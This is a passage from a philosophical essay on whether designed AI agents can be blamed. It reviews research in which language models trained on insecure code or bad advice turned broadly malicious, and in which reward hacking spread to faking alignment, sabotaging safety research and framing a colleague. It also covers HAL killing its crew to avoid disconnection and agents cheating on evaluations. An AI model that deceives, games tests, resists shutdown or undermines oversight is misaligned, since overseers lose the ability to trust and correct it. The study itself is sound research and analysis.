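4. A robot is not responsible for actions rooted in a compelled goal.

They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, questions everything he has believed, and ends up as a peace activist. We can easily imagine a man doing this, but they doubt that we can imagine a robot doing it.

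In 2016 they used the argument mainly to explain why people feel that robots are not responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they go further and claim that robots are not the kind of agent that anyone could appropriately hold responsible, and that they cannot be partly responsible either. If so, robots are exempt from blame altogether, and a defect cannot reduce it.

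Mele's own examples seem to weaken this argument. Athena, an adult created by magic, did not choose her values either, but she can drop them, and Mele thinks she could be responsible. The obstacle to holding robots responsible must then be that they cannot drop their goals, rather than that someone gave them goals. A roboticist can answer this objection by promising to build robots that can drop their goals.

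### Inborn desires and learning

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that learning can lead robots to do things their designers did not predict. They think this makes no difference, because the built-in goal steers what the robot learns. Altehenger and colleagues mention a reply in a footnote. People are also born with desires and acquire others as they grow up. If people can become responsible agents, it seems that machines can too.

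The argument that being designed excuses an AI system has a serious problem, because humans don't choose their starting points either. A baby does not choose to want milk, warmth and attention, and these wants shape much of what it learns. Most adults could not get rid of their wish to avoid pain, however hard they tried. If a starting point that someone cannot get rid of removed responsibility for everything that developed from it, nobody would be responsible for anything.

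Hakli and Mäkelä expect an objection like this and answer that the kind of determination matters. They think a robot's character comes from something close to manipulation, whereas a person's usually does not. But they also say that a compelled goal need not come from an agent, so they cannot base the difference on engineers giving robots their goals while evolution gives babies theirs.

A more relevant difference between people and AI systems is that people have many inborn desires, which often conflict. A hunger striker goes without food for a cause, and a shy child puts up with embarrassment to make a friend. Because no single desire is always strongest, people can use some of their desires to question others. A program that has only learned to raise one score may have no other goal it can use to question that one.

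That distinguishes a person from a chess program, but not from machines in general. Developers can train a model on conflicting rewards. Language models also learn from a huge amount of human writing, which contains arguments against nearly every goal a developer might reward.

A trained system also may not have its reward function as a goal. Developers use the function to adjust the system during training, and the finished system may never receive another score. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but plenty of people want no children. The payments assistant's case depends on whether it can shed the disposition that training left behind. If a bookkeeper mentions Friday's payroll and the assistant gives no weight to commission from then on, it has shed its preference. If no argument or experience could weaken the preference, Hakli and Mäkelä's description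 fits much better. Engineers would have to find out which is true of each system, so the argument cannot rule out every robot in advance.

### Design as hidden manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that machines are not morally responsible, because their design takes away their control over what they choose. Courtenage applies this even to machines with parts that do the same jobs as the procedures and policies that may make a company responsible. List also compares machines with companies.

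Courtenage's argument depends on a distinction between the options an agent has and its ability to choose among them. Suppose X wants Z to suffer, and secretly makes sure that Y can only do things that harm Z. X is then in much the same position as Black in Frankfurt's story. Y can still choose between ruining Z's reputation and emptying Z's bank account, and Courtenage thinks Y may be responsible for what he does, because he may be doing just what he wants. Suppose instead that X works on Y's mind, so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything but harm Z. Y's choice feels free to him, but Courtenage thinks he is not responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control, in which the victim does exactly what he wants, but someone else has secretly arranged what he wants.

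Courtenage thinks a machine's design limits what it can do and also determines what it believes and aims at. A program that reads faces to pick candidates for promotion, for example, cannot take up a different line of work. He thinks this is unavoidable, because people build machines to achieve their own goals and could not rely on a machine whose design left it free to want something else. He calls the result a permanent excuse, but it is closer to an exemption, since it covers everything the machine does.

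The analogy with manipulation is weaker than it looks, because X interferes with Y, who already has a mind of his own, just as the neuroscientists with the button interfere with Plum. Engineers who build a machine from nothing are more like Diana, who assembled Ernie's zygote, and it is much less clear that Ernie escapes blame than that Plum does. Y could complain that X took over his choices, but a new machine could not make that complaint, because it made no choices before it was built.

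#### How companies escape

Companies also have designers, the founders who write a company's purposes into its charter and without whom it could not exist. Courtenage thinks companies are still responsible, because their members are people. A board can change a company's policies because of what its members believe, and he thinks the members' free will forms part of the company's will. He adds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and that a company's design only partly controls what the company does. Developers and users can also change a machine, but they are not parts of it, so their freedom does not become the machine's.

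Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion about companies from much the same fact. They modelled their argument about robots on Mäkelä's earlier work on groups, in which he argued that it is unfair to hold a group itself responsible because its members choose its purpose and control everything it does. Which view is right depends on whether the members' freedom also belongs to the group.

The rule that only total manipulation excuses is hard to accept. The dean's brainwashers changed Beth's values but not her memory, intelligence or philosophical talent, yet that seems enough to affect how much credit she deserves for her long hours. If partial manipulation can reduce credit or blame, a company's design might reduce the company's blame too, and Courtenage needs another reason for treating companies and machines so differently.

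#### Chance and self-modification

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have argued that some machines act freely because they are not deterministic and could have acted differently. Courtenage replies that a random result is not an intention. If a woman rolls dice to decide which of two people to hurt, she is responsible because she chose that method. A machine uses randomness because its designers built it to, and it can select only among the options that the design allows. Courtenage's reply seems right. A payments assistant that used a random number to decide whether to lock up the wages would have no more control than one that compared commissions.

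Courtenage's answer to machines that rewrite themselves is less convincing. Some computer viruses alter their own code when anti-virus software might detect them. Courtenage argues that a machine can judge its design only by standards that came from the design, so any change it makes is still a product of the original manipulation. This shows that machines never choose their first standards, but people don't either, and those who reform themselves also have to start from something. When the mercenary turned against war, he must have judged it by some concern he already had, perhaps for the people he saw suffer. If his father had taught him that concern too, it would be odd to say that his father still controlled him when he joined the peace movement.

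#### A design weak enough to leave room for blame

Courtenage takes another objection more seriously. He imagines a robot with the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself. Its designers give it only a rough definition of happiness and leave it to learn the rest from happy people. He admits that a design this weak might leave the robot free enough to be responsible. Parents and teachers influence everyone, and he cites the philosopher Michael Garnett's view that people can have enough freedom despite such influence. Courtenage does not try to say where the threshold would be or how to measure it.

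A general goal can still have a strong influence on an agent. "Raise the firm's income" is very general, but it might settle nearly every choice the payments assistant makes about clients' money, while a specific rule like "Never make payments on a Sunday" leaves almost everything open. A better measure than generality is how far the agent can recognise and act on reasons against the goal its designers gave it. An assistant that leaves the wages alone despite its instruction to raise income has some freedom from that instruction. But this tests what the agent can do now, much like the reasons-responsiveness test that Fischer and Ravizza apply to people. An agent that passed it would have a good claim to be in control even if its designers had planned its character in detail.

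### Ruthlessness that somebody else caused

Altehenger and colleagues answer Hakli and Mäkelä by asking which kind of responsibility they mean. The philosophers who discuss manipulation most, such as Pereboom and Mele, are concerned with basic desert. Their intuition is that blaming a manipulated agent in a way that harms it would be unfair or undeserved. Someone can accept this about Tesber, the taxi that ran a man over to save time, and still judge it ruthless and disapprove of what it did.

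Hakli and Mäkelä might instead mean that Tesber is not responsible in the attributability sense either. They would then have to claim that an act expresses an agent's quality of will only if the agent controlled where its will came from. Altehenger and colleagues reject this claim by returning to Travis, the human driver who did the same thing. Even if Travis became ruthless because he grew up in a bad environment or was manipulated by evil neuroscientists, he is still ruthless, though it might be unfair to sanction him. They add that "ruthless", unlike "tall", is not a neutral description, so if running the man over expresses Travis's ruthlessness, that is enough to make disapproval fitting.

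This argument is convincing, and it works better for machines than for some people. Suppose the neuroscientists had changed Travis the night before the killing, after he had driven carefully for thirty years. His wife could say that the killing showed what the scientists had done to him and nothing about the man she married. If a machine can have a character at all, its only character is the one its makers gave it, so nobody could defend Tesber by pointing to a gentler character it had before.

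Hakli and Mäkelä have a stronger point about accountability. If a machine could neither drop its goal nor act against it, it never had a fair chance to meet the demand that it behave better. But the same would be true of a clerk whose greed was too strong for him to act against, whether it came from a designer, a tumour or his grandfather. The demand is unfair because the agent could not act against its goal, which is the narrower version of premise 4. If a machine could act against its goal but didn't, the fact that engineers had chosen the goal would not excuse it.

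The case for excusing the machine is strongest when the question is basic desert, because the machine did not make itself. But Pereboom's reasoning also excuses the ordinary greedy clerk, as it did when applied to the designed clerk.

### What it would take to build a responsible agent

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) calls the claim that designing an agent always deprives it of the autonomy it would need to be responsible the "Design Hypothesis". He thinks designed systems generally do lack this autonomy, but that the hypothesis is false because some kinds of design could provide it. In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), he takes philosophers' replies to design cases, such as Ernie's, and applies them to artificial agents. He argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories constrain the designer much more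 than others.

The constraints follow from what each theory requires of an agent:

| What responsibility requires | What the designer would have to do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| The right psychology now, whatever its history (Frankfurt) | Build an agent that endorses the desires it acts on | Accepting that Beth is as responsible as Ann |
| No compelled values (Mele in 1995) | Leave the agent able to weaken or drop its values | The agent may drop good values as well as bad ones |
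| A history of taking responsibility (Fischer and Ravizza) | Let the agent learn from experience that others may fairly resent what it does | Time, because the designer cannot simply install the belief |
| That nobody else arranged the act | Avoid aiming at particular acts | Less assurance about what the agent will do |
| That determinism is false | Make the agent's choices undetermined without leaving them to chance | Solving a problem that philosophers have not solved for people |

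Frankfurt's account is the easiest for an engineer to satisfy, because it places no limits on how the agent came to be as it is. But it implies that if a company built an agent that wholeheartedly wanted to cheat its clients, the agent would be fully to blame for doing what the company built it to do. Some people will find this unacceptable, though it is easier to accept if the company is fully to blame too.

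Requiring that an agent be able to drop its values raises a more practical problem. The care home would prefer an assistant that could never stop caring about payroll, however clever the argument for taking the commission. An assistant that could reconsider all its values might be more open to blame but also less safe to use. The requirement may be too strong even for people. An honest bookkeeper may be unable to bring herself to take the staff's wages, and her employer admires her for it. Mele could answer that she helped make herself so honest, but then the agent must also have helped shape its own values in the past.

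Fischer and Ravizza's account raises a problem that does not come up for people. Suppose a developer lets an assistant work for a year, and it learns from clients' complaints that they can fairly resent what it does. The developer then copies it to forty other firms. Each copy shares this belief, but only the original received the complaints. Someone would have to decide whether a copy inherits the original's ownership of its decisions or must learn the lesson again.

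Gudmunsen suspects that artificial agents will normally either respond to moral reasons or be autonomous, but not both. A machine that has the right moral answers because its designers supplied them is deferring to their judgement, and he thinks this keeps it from being responsible. He believes the most promising solution is to let artificial agents evolve, as people did, until they respond to moral reasons in their own way. That would reduce the designer's influence on the agent, but it would also leave the designer with much less control over the agent's values, so a firm that wanted reliable bookkeeping would have little reason to try it.

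### HAL's orders

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew. In *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), Dennett considers whether such a machine could be guilty of murder, concentrating on mens rea, the "guilty mind" that the law requires for serious crimes. In a draft of the essay, *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), he discusses Deep Blue, a chess computer whose moves people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He thinks these skeletal beliefs and desires are "not quite" enough for a guilty mind. It is hard to see what they lack, though, because a computer that can only play chess has no opportunity to do anything culpable. Hakli and Mäkelä report that Dennett also thinks responsibility requires higher-order attitudes, such as beliefs about one's own desires, and that he saw little evidence of them in the robots of the time.

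This test concerns what a machine can think and want, so a machine that passed it would not be excused merely because somebody had built it. But HAL could plead that its orders conflicted with its design. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL is made to give accurate information but is ordered to hide the real purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL begins to make mistakes, and when the men discuss disconnecting it, it attacks them.

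A conflict between orders can be an ordinary excuse. If HAL could not both answer a question honestly and keep the secret, it is not to blame for failing to do both. But neither order required it to kill anyone. It could have told the astronauts that it was unable to answer, or asked mission control to release it from one of the orders. The conflict would reduce HAL's blame for the deaths only if it had damaged HAL's judgement, as two nights without sleep might damage a doctor's. HAL would then have a plea like "He wasn't himself", which could justify blaming it less. The people who gave the orders might also be to blame, but that would not reduce HAL's blame.

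The same distinction applies to the payments assistant. Suppose the firm had told it never to leave more than £10,000 idle overnight and always to pay clients' wages on time. On Thursday evening it could not have followed both rules. It would have had an excellent excuse for leaving the £60,000 where it was, because a night's lost interest matters far less than the payroll. Locking the money up for a year would have been much harder to excuse. If its training had made it react to idle cash with something like panic, so that it could no longer weigh one rule against the other, it might have had a case for mitigation based on what the conflict did to its reasoning.

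### Designing a system and designing an act

Diana made Ernie to bring about one particular event, but the developers of a language model have no such event in mind. They choose the data it learns from and the behaviour they reward, and then they find out how it behaves. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* notes that even programmers are often surprised by what their programs do after learning. So it may seem wrong to say that anyone designed what such a model does.

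Gudmunsen argues that machine-learning systems are still designed. He defines design as intentionally creating or modifying a physical material so that the resulting system has a function. Tying a rough sponge to a stick to scratch your back counts as design, but just picking up the stick does not. The function can be very broad, as when someone designs a material to be strong with no particular use in mind. A language model easily meets this definition, since its developers deliberately adjust it until it does what they want.

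He also requires that the function explain much of what the system does. A scientist who changes one gene in an embryo to make the person resistant to cancer has not designed that person, because resistance to cancer explains hardly anything the person will do. Dogs are a borderline case, because centuries of selective breeding explain a good deal of how a sheepdog behaves, but nobody wrote a plan for one.

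Breeding is a helpful comparison for training. Suppose a breeder wants good guard dogs and breeds only his most suspicious ones. One of their descendants bites a postman. The breeder did not plan the bite, but he did choose the suspicious temperament that led to it. If he had selected only for thick fur, and the suspicious temperament had come with it, he would not have chosen the temperament either. He would still have designed the dog to some extent, but not the trait that caused the harm.

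Developers can likewise design a system without designing all of its dispositions. In the payments case, the developers who rewarded the model for such transfers designed its readiness to make them, even if they had never heard of the care home. The developers who rewarded the model for raising the firm's income designed a payments system but produced that readiness by accident. The function they gave the system still helps to explain the transfer, which did raise income. The coding error is further from design, because it went against what the developers specified.

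These differences matter especially to arguments that rely on Kane's covert control, which needs a controller who gets what he wants. The developers who rewarded income did not want the care home to miss its payroll, so Courtenage cannot easily say that they manipulated the assistant into making the transfer. He could say that they controlled its general aim. But if manipulation into the act were what excused the assistant, an assistant that harmed people against its makers' wishes would have less of an excuse than one that deliberately harmed them for its makers. That is a strange result when both assistants care equally little about the staff and had equally little say in how they turned out.

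Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this result because, on their account, a compelled goal need not come from anyone's intention. A preference for commission that the assistant couldn't shed would count against its autonomy whether its developers wanted the preference or produced it by accident. The reply from attributability doesn't depend on the developers' intentions either. They never meant to build an assistant that would lock up a care home's wages, and this may affect how much blame they deserve, but the assistant is still just as indifferent to the people who were waiting for their pay.

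## Experiments that train harmful behaviour into language models

The payments assistant's developers rewarded it for raising the firm's income and unintentionally gave it a harmful tendency. Since 2025, researchers have deliberately reproduced this kind of effect in language models, which they can train, question and retrain as often as they like. Their results bear on the first two premises of the argument from defects, that the harm came from a disposition of the agent and that the disposition came from a defect or a design.

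### How training forms a tendency

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Training changes the weights and leaves the program as it was. It usually has three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The model predicts the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and an automatic procedure keeps adjusting the weights to make the right word more likely. The model learns to continue a medical textbook, and also a villain's speech in a novel.
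2. **Fine-tuning.** Developers repeat the process with a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with helpful answers.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people's preferences, from another AI model or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

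Training can give a model a preference for commission over wages without anyone writing that preference as a rule. The preference would depend on many weights that also affect other behaviour, so an engineer could read every line of the program without finding it. A coding error is easier to find. But if the error were in the program that scored the model's answers during training, correcting it afterwards would not change the model, because the weights would already reflect the wrong scores.

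### Insecure code and broad hostility

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended or with ordinary human values. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

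Betley's team trained two other groups of models for comparison. One group learned from the same requests, answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly hostile. The researchers suggested that a flaw supplied on request can be explained without supposing that the assistant means harm, while a hidden flaw is harder to explain that way.

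Training on an act that suggested ill will affected the model's behaviour everywhere, but training on the same act with an innocent explanation seemed not to. The effect depended on the attitude the act suggested, which is close to Strawson's point that we resent someone who treads on our hand out of malice more than someone who does it by accident.

A later test weakens this result a little. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the legitimate-purpose examples. It behaved well on ordinary questions, but an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt said that the questions were for a class and for legitimate purposes only. With the same wording, models trained on secure code stayed close to zero, and GPT-4o trained on the legitimate-purpose examples reached only 0.3%. The innocent explanation therefore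 prevented most of the spread, but not all of it in GPT-4.1.

The effect also occurs without code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on questions about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. In every subject, training on wrong answers, whether blatantly or subtly wrong, produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Misalignment also spread when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice from o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. That model received only scores and had no malicious examples to copy.

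In the other experiments, somebody chose bad training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that good data can also cause harm. Four models learned from examples of good behaviour about privacy, safety or gender equality, and then behaved worse on questions about the same subject. After training on privacy, a small Llama model gave misaligned answers in 31.2% of the privacy tests. The harm was mostly limited to the subject of the training. This result most resembles the case of the payments assistant that acquired its tendency by accident, because nothing in the examples was wrong and nobody wanted the outcome.

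### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, as when a program passes its tests but does not solve the problem. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported using reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that allowed such cheating. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to fake agreement with their developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting. Those models still cheated, but the cheating did not lead to broader misbehaviour.

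In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model five times under each condition on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model, working as a trading assistant, would frame a human colleague for an offence to expand its own role. Models that had learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, but those that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that never learned to.

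Not every team has found such a large effect. Jose and Stastny mention another replication from 2026 in which permission made no measurable difference. In the OpenAI study, models that cheated on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Cheating can spread to other behaviour, but how far seems to depend on the model and the tasks.

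In the payments case, suppose two copies of the assistant learn to make the same transfers, one from examples where clients had agreed to lock up their money and the other from examples where nobody had asked them. If the permission result applies here, the second copy is more likely to start harming clients in other ways. A single transfer would not reveal this difference, so anyone judging the assistant's character would need to see how it behaves in other situations.

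### Whether the tendency sits in one part of the model

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate patterns called features. Many features are active mainly for one recognisable topic or style. The researchers compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training, and narrowed them down to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models made such answers less common.

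Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. A malicious character would give bad car advice, so training on bad car advice makes the model more likely to write as such a character and to show the character's other habits. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open models. Models trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for models trained on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model, Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate to 62%. Weakening one feature in misaligned versions of Gemma 2 lowered it to about 1%. The researchers also tried 50 randomly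 chosen features in each of three models, and these almost never produced coherent malicious answers, which suggests that the effect depends on the particular feature and not on disturbing the model's activity in general.

These results are good evidence that the harmful answers have a common internal cause, and they come close to satisfying List's test for causal control. But a feature is a pattern across many units that also take part in other patterns, so it isn't a separate component that an engineer could remove. Wang and colleagues found that different harmful datasets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any one feature. In the open models, only about a fifth of the features that looked relevant could induce misalignment, and some of the strongest were poor at suppressing it.

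Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors takes a related approach. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). Developers can subtract the vector while the model writes. They can also add it during fine-tuning, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights, and then remove it afterwards.

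Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the second method on three open models, using training data that gave the models these traits at rates of 89% or more. At its strongest setting, the method reduced sycophancy in a Llama model to 28%, but hallucination only to 95%. It also had unintended effects. In one Qwen model, the hallucination vector cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful content from 72% to 4%, which is welcome but suggests that the vector affects more than hallucination. Each result comes from a single training run, so repeat runs may give different figures.

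### How much retraining removes it

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. Retraining on the same number of examples of good health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced the figure to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

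Ordinary tests can also miss misalignment that remains after corrective training. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, and it then almost never gave a misaligned answer to a plain question. When they told it to format its answers like the code in its harmful training, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for a model without that training. Much more misalignment remained when they mixed the harmful and helpful examples from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of plain questions but to 22.3% of questions with the code formatting.

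Recovery also varies with the size of the model. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three versions of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then retrained them on the correct answers. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, counting only the worst of ten answers to each question. The largest version's score fell from 0.80 after the harmful training to 0.18 after retraining, and the two smaller versions improved less.

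*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents looked for training methods to remove ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to two days, proposing methods, trying them on a small model for about half an hour at a time, and sharing their results. The rules excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

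The best method for each failure improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which those researchers made proposals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because each human idea got one attempt while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150.

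These methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In tests on sycophancy, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Nobody has checked whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

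A tendency that disappears after training on 120 examples may still have been part of the model's character. If a clerk stopped taking clients' money after one afternoon's training course, we might think she had a bad habit rather than deep greed, but that is because she would have thought about what the course taught her and changed her own mind. The researchers changed the model's weights directly, so their success does not answer Hakli and Mäkelä's question of whether a machine can shed a goal through its own psychology. Easy removal matters more for judging the developers, who have less excuse for leaving a known tendency in place.

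### Cues and reasons

An agent that responds to reasons behaves differently when the reasons change. Misaligned models' behaviour often changes with context in ways that have little to do with reasons. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

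Fishing is not a reason to harm anyone, so a model that becomes malicious when the topic is fishing or the sea lacks the understandable pattern of responses to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require for moral responsibility.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that gave it a hidden Hitler persona, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Including this instruction in training was supposed to keep the persona from appearing later, and it nearly always did when later prompts contained no instruction. But when the researchers told some of these models never to adopt an unexpected character, the persona often came back. A person who understood that instruction would have avoided the persona. These models seem to have reacted more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning, although the results varied a great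 deal between training runs.

The experiments with permission are more encouraging, because training on insecure code had very different effects depending on why the user wanted the code. A reader who understood the request would notice that difference. But these results concern what the models learned during training, not whether a misaligned model will stop when someone gives it a good reason.

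To find out how far these models respond to moral reasons, researchers would have to vary the reasons themselves. They could tell the payments assistant that the money is for Friday's wages, then change the number of staff who would go unpaid and see whether the transfers became rarer as the harm increased. They would also have to change the wording while keeping the reason the same. If the assistant stopped making transfers when told "the staff will not be paid" but not when told "payroll will fail", it would probably be responding to a phrase. The experiments described here mostly vary cues, so they leave that question open.

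Dependence on context also makes it harder to say what has the harmful disposition. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask what the subject of a language model's mental states would be, if it has any. One candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation. They think two views that distinguish subjects by persona are also promising. If the malicious persona counted as a separate subject, removing it would be more like replacing an offender than reforming one, and the remaining model would not be to blame for what the persona had done.

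### What models report about their own tendencies

A model can warn people about its own harmful tendency only if it can detect that tendency. *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), another paper by Betley and colleagues, found that models sometimes can. The researchers fine-tuned models to take risks or write insecure code without describing this behaviour to them. Afterwards the models could describe it, even without examples in the prompt. This counts against the idea that a model must be unaware of how training has changed it.

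Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether such reports change when the tendency does. They had their GPT-4.1 models rate themselves on questions such as whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for misalignment was 0.04 before the harmful training, 0.53 after it and 0.19 after retraining. Across 15 models, how harmful a model rated itself correlated strongly with how harmfully it behaved (0.79).

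Other models describe themselves very inaccurately. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice nearly always chose the misaligned description. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice chose the well-behaved description every time, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to between 65% and 97% of the test questions. When the insecure-code version had to pick out its own answers, it recognised 97% of the harmless ones but only 14% of the very harmful ones.

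Even a model's accurate report about itself may not come from self-examination. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model that has taken on a malicious persona can call itself malicious simply because such a character would. Similarly, an actor playing Iago could describe Iago's motives correctly without examining his own.

Jose and Stastny found that a model's stated opinion of cheating was a poor guide to how misaligned it became. Before teaching models to cheat, they trained them on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The models then spoke well of cheating and kept to this view in debate. The researchers hoped that this opinion would work like permission and stop the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. Instead, these models became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents,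 with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

There is also some evidence that training on a model's self-reports can pass on its tendencies. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on statements that a misaligned version had made about itself, and the original became misaligned too. Statements from the original model did not have a similar effect. Developers who ask a model about its tendencies should therefore be careful about using the answers as training data.

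The most useful of these findings for judging blame is that models vary so much in self-knowledge. If the payments assistant could tell that it undervalued clients' needs, and could have said so before it touched the wages, it might deserve more blame for staying silent. If it was like the insecure-code version of Qwen, nobody could reasonably expect it to give a warning.

### Whether the model could have resisted

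Most misaligned models behave well much of the time, but this does not by itself show that they can restrain themselves. In the study of four open models, even the worst gave a misaligned answer to only about a third of the questions. Kaiserman's proposal measures control by how often an agent would respond to a reason to refrain, and a harmless answer may not be a response to any such reason. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software then picks one partly at random, so a model may answer the same question harmfully one time and harmlessly the next by chance. Similarly, a clerk who rolled a die before each transfer and took the money only on a six would usually leave it alone without restraining herself.

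Disturbing a model while it is writing gives more direct evidence. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed models' internal activity towards something irrelevant to the question. Llama-3.3-70B broke off in 3.8% of cases with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the disturbance continued. Smaller models did this less often. This looks something like self-control, but the models were recovering from a push towards irrelevance, and recovering from a push towards malice may be harder or easier. Recovery in 3.8% of cases also does not show that the model could have recovered in the rest.

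It is equally uncertain whether these models have a will that their harmful acts could express. Strengthening the toxic persona feature makes a model write malicious things, but this does not show that the model has a desire to hurt anyone. A novelist's idea of a murderer also causes her to write cruel sentences, without her wanting to hurt anyone. The persona explanation fits equally well whether the model has become indifferent to people or is continuing a story about an indifferent assistant.

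Whether a model is in some sense playing a part matters less when it can act, because an assistant that moves £60,000 out of the payroll account does real damage either way. Altehenger and colleagues could say that the assistant's behaviour shows its indifference, provided that it has desires at all. Reinforcement learning might have given it some, according to the theory that ties desire to learning from rewards, but none of these experiments would reveal any if desire depends on feeling. Even if the assistant did want the commission, anyone who held it accountable for the transfer would still have to show that it could have left the money in the account.

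## How a tumour differs from a bug and from training

A tumour, a coding error and training can each produce an assistant that puts commission ahead of a care home's wages. Whether the difference in cause matters depends on whether blame is based on the agent's quality of will, its responsiveness to reasons or its history. The comparison assumes that an AI system can be blameworthy, which is far from certain.

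### An earlier character

The clerk with the tumour handled other people's money carefully for twenty years before the growth changed her. Training, by contrast, gives a language model its first character. The model's weights start out as more or less random numbers, and at that point it can't even finish a sentence.

Later fine-tuning is more like the tumour. GPT-4o was a helpful assistant until researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code, after which it began to praise Nazis. Someone who had used it every day might well have felt that something had happened to it.

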